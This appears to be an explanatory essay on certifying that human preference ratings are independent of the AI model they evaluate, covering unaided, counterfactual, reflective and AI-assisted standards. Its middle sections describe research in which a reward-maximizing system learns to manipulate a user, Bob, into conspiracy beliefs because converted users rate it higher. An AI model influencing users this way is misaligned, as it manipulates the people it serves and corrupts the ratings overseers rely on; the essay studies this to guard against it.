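Suppose a supplier could prove that its annotators work without AI, and that their ratings have shifted since 2021 because of the assistants they use at home. The developer would still have to decide whether to treat the old ratings as the standard and correct for the change, or accept that people now think differently. It could hardly recruit annotators whom no assistant has influenced if nearly everyone uses one.

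A certificate gives grounds for calling a body of human data independent of a named model and states a margin of error. The choice of standard determines what a supplier can put in it. The standard could be what people say when they judge an item alone, what they would say if they had never used the model, or what they would endorse after reflection with full information. It could also be what they say with AI's help, if that is how people now think.

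### What people say alone

The best argument for certifying unaided judgement is that a supplier can supervise annotators and show that they worked alone. School exams work the same way. An examiner checks that a pupil wrote her essay on Hamlet herself, without trying to work out what she would think of the play if she had never seen a film of it. Unaided judgement also prevents the inflated scores that copying produced in the worked example.

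But it allows influence. A certificate that an annotator worked alone can be true even if she learned her mistakes from the model.

The word "unaided" also suggests that the annotator already has a settled opinion. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research in which people form their preferences while answering. People favour a medical treatment more when the question gives its survival rate instead of the equivalent mortality rate. Their preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. This is a problem for measuring people's true preferences, but less of one for independence, because a leading question biases the answers without making them depend on a model. The threat to independence would be greater if the model under test had helped to write the question.

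### When a system can change the person it serves

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes the choice of standard. It starts from a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a system that acts in steps. At each step the system chooses an action, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system looks for the policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total score.

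The dynamic reward Markov decision process extends the standard model by adding the person's state of mind, θ, which includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs and emotions. Each state of mind has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state of mind. The same action can therefore get different scores, so someone has to decide which score to use.

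In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. If it shows him theories, he is a believer in the next round. If it does nothing, he is a sceptic. He scores the system's actions as follows:

| Bob's state of mind | System shows theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | −100 | 10 |
| Believer | 100 | −100 |

Suppose Bob starts as a sceptic and the system adds up the scores he gives at the time. Over ten rounds, doing nothing scores 10 × 10 = 100. Showing him theories every time scores −100 in the first round and 9 × 100 = 900 afterwards, a total of 800, so the highest-scoring policy is to convert him. Even over three rounds, converting him scores higher, 100 to 30.

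If Bob's state of mind at the end determines every score, converting him scores higher even in a single round, by 100 to 10. Carroll and colleagues suggest, under simplifying assumptions, that training on preference data may resemble this rule, because annotators rate a reply after reading it. The woman who quarrelled with her sister was in the same position as these annotators.

If the system goes by Bob's state of mind at the start, it leaves him alone. But if he was already a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the system would follow the same rule and draw him back to his belief whenever he began to doubt.

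Diana, in a second example, has the same scores as Bob. She is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge now, but once she has exercised she will be glad of it and want more nudges on other tired days. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule that uses only the scores must treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and the table applies each one to a sceptical Bob and a tired Diana over ten rounds.

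| Whose scores count | What the system does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Changes both | Rewards influence that pays off later |
| The person at the end | Changes both | Ignores all earlier objections |
| The person at the start | Leaves both alone | Can lock in the views she started with |
| The person as she would have been without the system | Leaves both alone | Gives up on improving her judgement |
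| The person at each moment, if the system may not change her | Leaves both alone | Forbids useful influence too |
| The person now, ignoring later rounds | Leaves both alone | Still allows quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One privileged state of mind | Depends on which one | Someone has to choose it |
| Every possible state of mind, each of which must be at least as content as without the system | Leaves both alone | Often allows no action at all |

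Some of the cautious rules can even lead a system to influence people. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

One might object that these results depend on invented numbers. If the sceptical Bob scored his first exposure at −1,000, leaving him alone would score higher over ten rounds, though converting him would score higher again from 13 rounds on. Carroll and colleagues reply that adding up the scores assumes a sceptic's points are worth the same as a believer's, which philosophers dispute. They accept that a fuller description might distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. That seems right, because most people would want to know whether the system misled Bob and whether Diana had signed up for a trainer. Ratings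 don't contain this information, so a certificate has to record separately how AI could have affected the annotators.

### What people would say without the system

The judgement people would hold if they had never used the system comes closest to independence as defined here, because the system has not influenced it. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's evaluations would have developed if the system had done nothing.

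Nobody can observe that alternative history, and it isn't clear what would have happened in it. Without one company's assistant, an annotator might have used a competitor's, which makes many of the same mistakes, or no AI at all. People who have never used an assistant are also a poor substitute. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, estimated AI use fell by 0.18 percentage points with each year of a worker's age, or about seven points over 40 years. A group of non-users would therefore probably be older than average, and could still have picked up AI habits from other people.

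A more basic objection is that this standard throws away what people have learned. An annotator might have learned how compound interest works from an assistant, and it would be odd to prefer her earlier, confused answers. But independence concerns errors, and learning a correct method from a model does not create a shared error. The objection is therefore weak where a right answer exists, but much stronger when the assistant has changed what someone values, because people can then disagree about whether she has learned something or merely changed.

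### What people would endorse on reflection

Reflection may separate good influence from bad. If Bob learned how the system had selected what he saw, he might reject his new beliefs, whereas Diana might be grateful for her nudge even after hearing every argument for staying on the sofa. As the table shows, this standard privileges the state of mind of a well-informed and thoughtful person.

No annotator reaches that state. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Roderick Firth, whose ideal observer would have to be omniscient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to ask what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. A developer can only approximate that state by giving annotators evidence and time to reflect. Someone has to select the evidence, and if an AI assistant does, its errors can affect the annotators' reflection too.

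In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) accept informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people's values can also drift, or people can deliberately take up a new way of life, and their new values are then no better informed than the old ones. In these cases, more information doesn't determine which values should count.

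Second thoughts aren't always better either. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six appeared twice in every session. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answers to these repeated comparisons 6% to 20% of the time on average. They did so more often when the comparison involved many trade-offs. Some people considered fewer facts about the patients over time, while others' answers seemed to vary at random. A developer who sees only the choices can't tell whether someone who uses fewer facts has found a clearer principle or become bored.

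### What people say with AI's help

*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* predicts that as language models become part of everyday work, the line between human and synthetic data will blur and people's thresholds for concern will shift. The same reasoning can be extended to opinions formed with AI. Nobody expects an accountant to check a budget without a spreadsheet. If most voters came to read party manifestos with an AI assistant, the opinions they would form without one would describe a situation that rarely occurs. Similarly, a company that wants to know whether its customers are satisfied needs the judgements they actually make, even if they make them with AI.

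The comparison with a spellchecker fails when annotators use a model to judge the same model, because a spellchecker doesn't supply the opinion.

Accepting whatever people now think also means that training rewards the assistant for influencing them. Bob's conversion is a success if judged by his final state of mind. AI-assisted judgement is therefore a reasonable standard for measuring current opinion or satisfaction, but a bad one for finding out whether the assistant has led people astray.

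### Judging replies by the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question the assumption behind all these standards that someone's preferences should be the target. They point out that annotators usually answer a narrower question, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. Their ratings are evidence about what makes a good assistant, and may not match what the annotators themselves would enjoy. For example, most users might like an assistant that can produce copyrighted stories, but still accept that copyright holders should be able to forbid it.

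On this view, a change in annotators' tastes doesn't change the standard, although it may make them better or worse at applying it. A developer could write the standard down and check ratings against it. But the people who must agree on the standard also use assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want a good assistant to let people's values grow without manipulating them, which requires the distinction that was missing in the cases of Bob and Diana. Still, people can read a written standard and object to it, whereas they may not notice a habit that thousands of annotators share.

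*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) builds on this argument, noting that preference training still fixes its standard when the data is collected, while users and the world keep changing. Kanwal and Tran propose that developers govern how preferences form over time, so that people's preferences change based on evidence and in ways they endorse on reflection. This is a sensible goal for designing an assistant, but a supplier who has to certify a set of ratings would still need to distinguish learning from manipulation.

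### A certificate for checking arithmetic

Suppose annotators decide whether worked sums are correct, and the developer uses their verdicts to test how well model M checks arithmetic. The choice of standard hardly matters here, because a careful person would aim for the same answer whether working alone, without M's influence, or after reflection. Using a calculator is fine too.

The developer can take a random sample of 300 items on which the annotators and M agree and check the labels with exact software. If the software finds no mistakes, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of the agreed labels are wrong. In that case, errors shared with M can raise its measured accuracy by at most about one point, and the developer doesn't need to know whether they came from copying, anchoring or influence.

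The certificate could state that, for this set of sums and the September 2026 version of M, shared errors, however they arose, affect at most 1% of the labels that agree with M. It would not cover M's successor, which may make different mistakes and agree with annotators on different items, so the developer would have to draw a new sample for that model.

### Certificates for rating political advice

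No software can verify which of two replies about rent control gives better advice, and it may be unclear what the ratings measure. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) examined the conversations about values and controversial topics in PRISM, the dataset described earlier. Only 11.4% of the feedback explicitly gave agreement with the person's values as the reason for a choice, and people chose mostly on general quality. Some may have relied on their values without saying so, but a supplier still couldn't present such ratings as a record of political values. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) recommends stating both the behaviour in question and the concept behind it, such as a preference or a norm. A certificate should therefore quote the question annotators answered, because they can judge the same reply differently when asked "Does this reply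 present the main arguments fairly?" than when asked "Which reply would you rather receive?"

The table gives hypothetical certificates for ratings from September 2026, in which people chose between M's reply and a competitor's.

| Standard | What the certificate could say | Route excluded | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | Remote and supervised raters' support for M differs by 1 point, ± 3 | Copying and anchoring that shift support by more than 4 points | Influence from past use |
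| Without M | Since raters began using M, support for its replies has risen by 3 points, ± 2.4 | None | How much of the rise M caused |
| On reflection | A week after reading arguments from both sides, 88% of raters stood by their choice, ± 2 | None | Whether the arguments were balanced and sufficient |
| With AI | Raters who could consult assistant N, but not M, chose M's reply 54% of the time, ± 3 | Direct help from M | Errors that N and M share |

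The first row assumes that the supplier randomly assigned 1,100 people to supervised work and 20,000 to remote work, and that each person gave one rating. The four-point limit applies to the average, so larger shifts on particular questions could cancel out.

In the second row, 1,000 people rated the same pairs before they first used M and again in September 2026. About half chose M's reply the first time. Later, 90 switched to M's reply and 60 switched away from it. The 150 changes alone would prove little, since 15% is within the range of changes that Keswani and colleagues found over two weeks. But random changes should be about equally common in both directions, so the difference of 30 people, or three percentage points, suggests a real shift. It could have come from M, a political campaign or other assistants.

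For the same reason, the 12% who changed their choice in the third row don't show that reflection improved anything. A comparison group that waited a week without reading the arguments would help separate the effect of reflection from ordinary inconsistency.

For a test of M, most developers could currently support only the first certificate, and they should state in it that it doesn't exclude influence. The second addresses the more important question for political advice, but less precisely. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* cites research in which language models' opinions were closer to those of liberal, wealthy people and showed a pro-environmental bias. If users absorb such a bias, they may come to see replies that share it as balanced, and the developer would then not see the bias in their ratings. This is a strong reason not to use AI-assisted judgement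 as the standard for this task.

Every certificate also needs a date. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* warns that its estimates will quickly become outdated as assistants and their users change. A certificate for political advice could expire even sooner if a campaign changes people's opinions or an update changes those M expresses.
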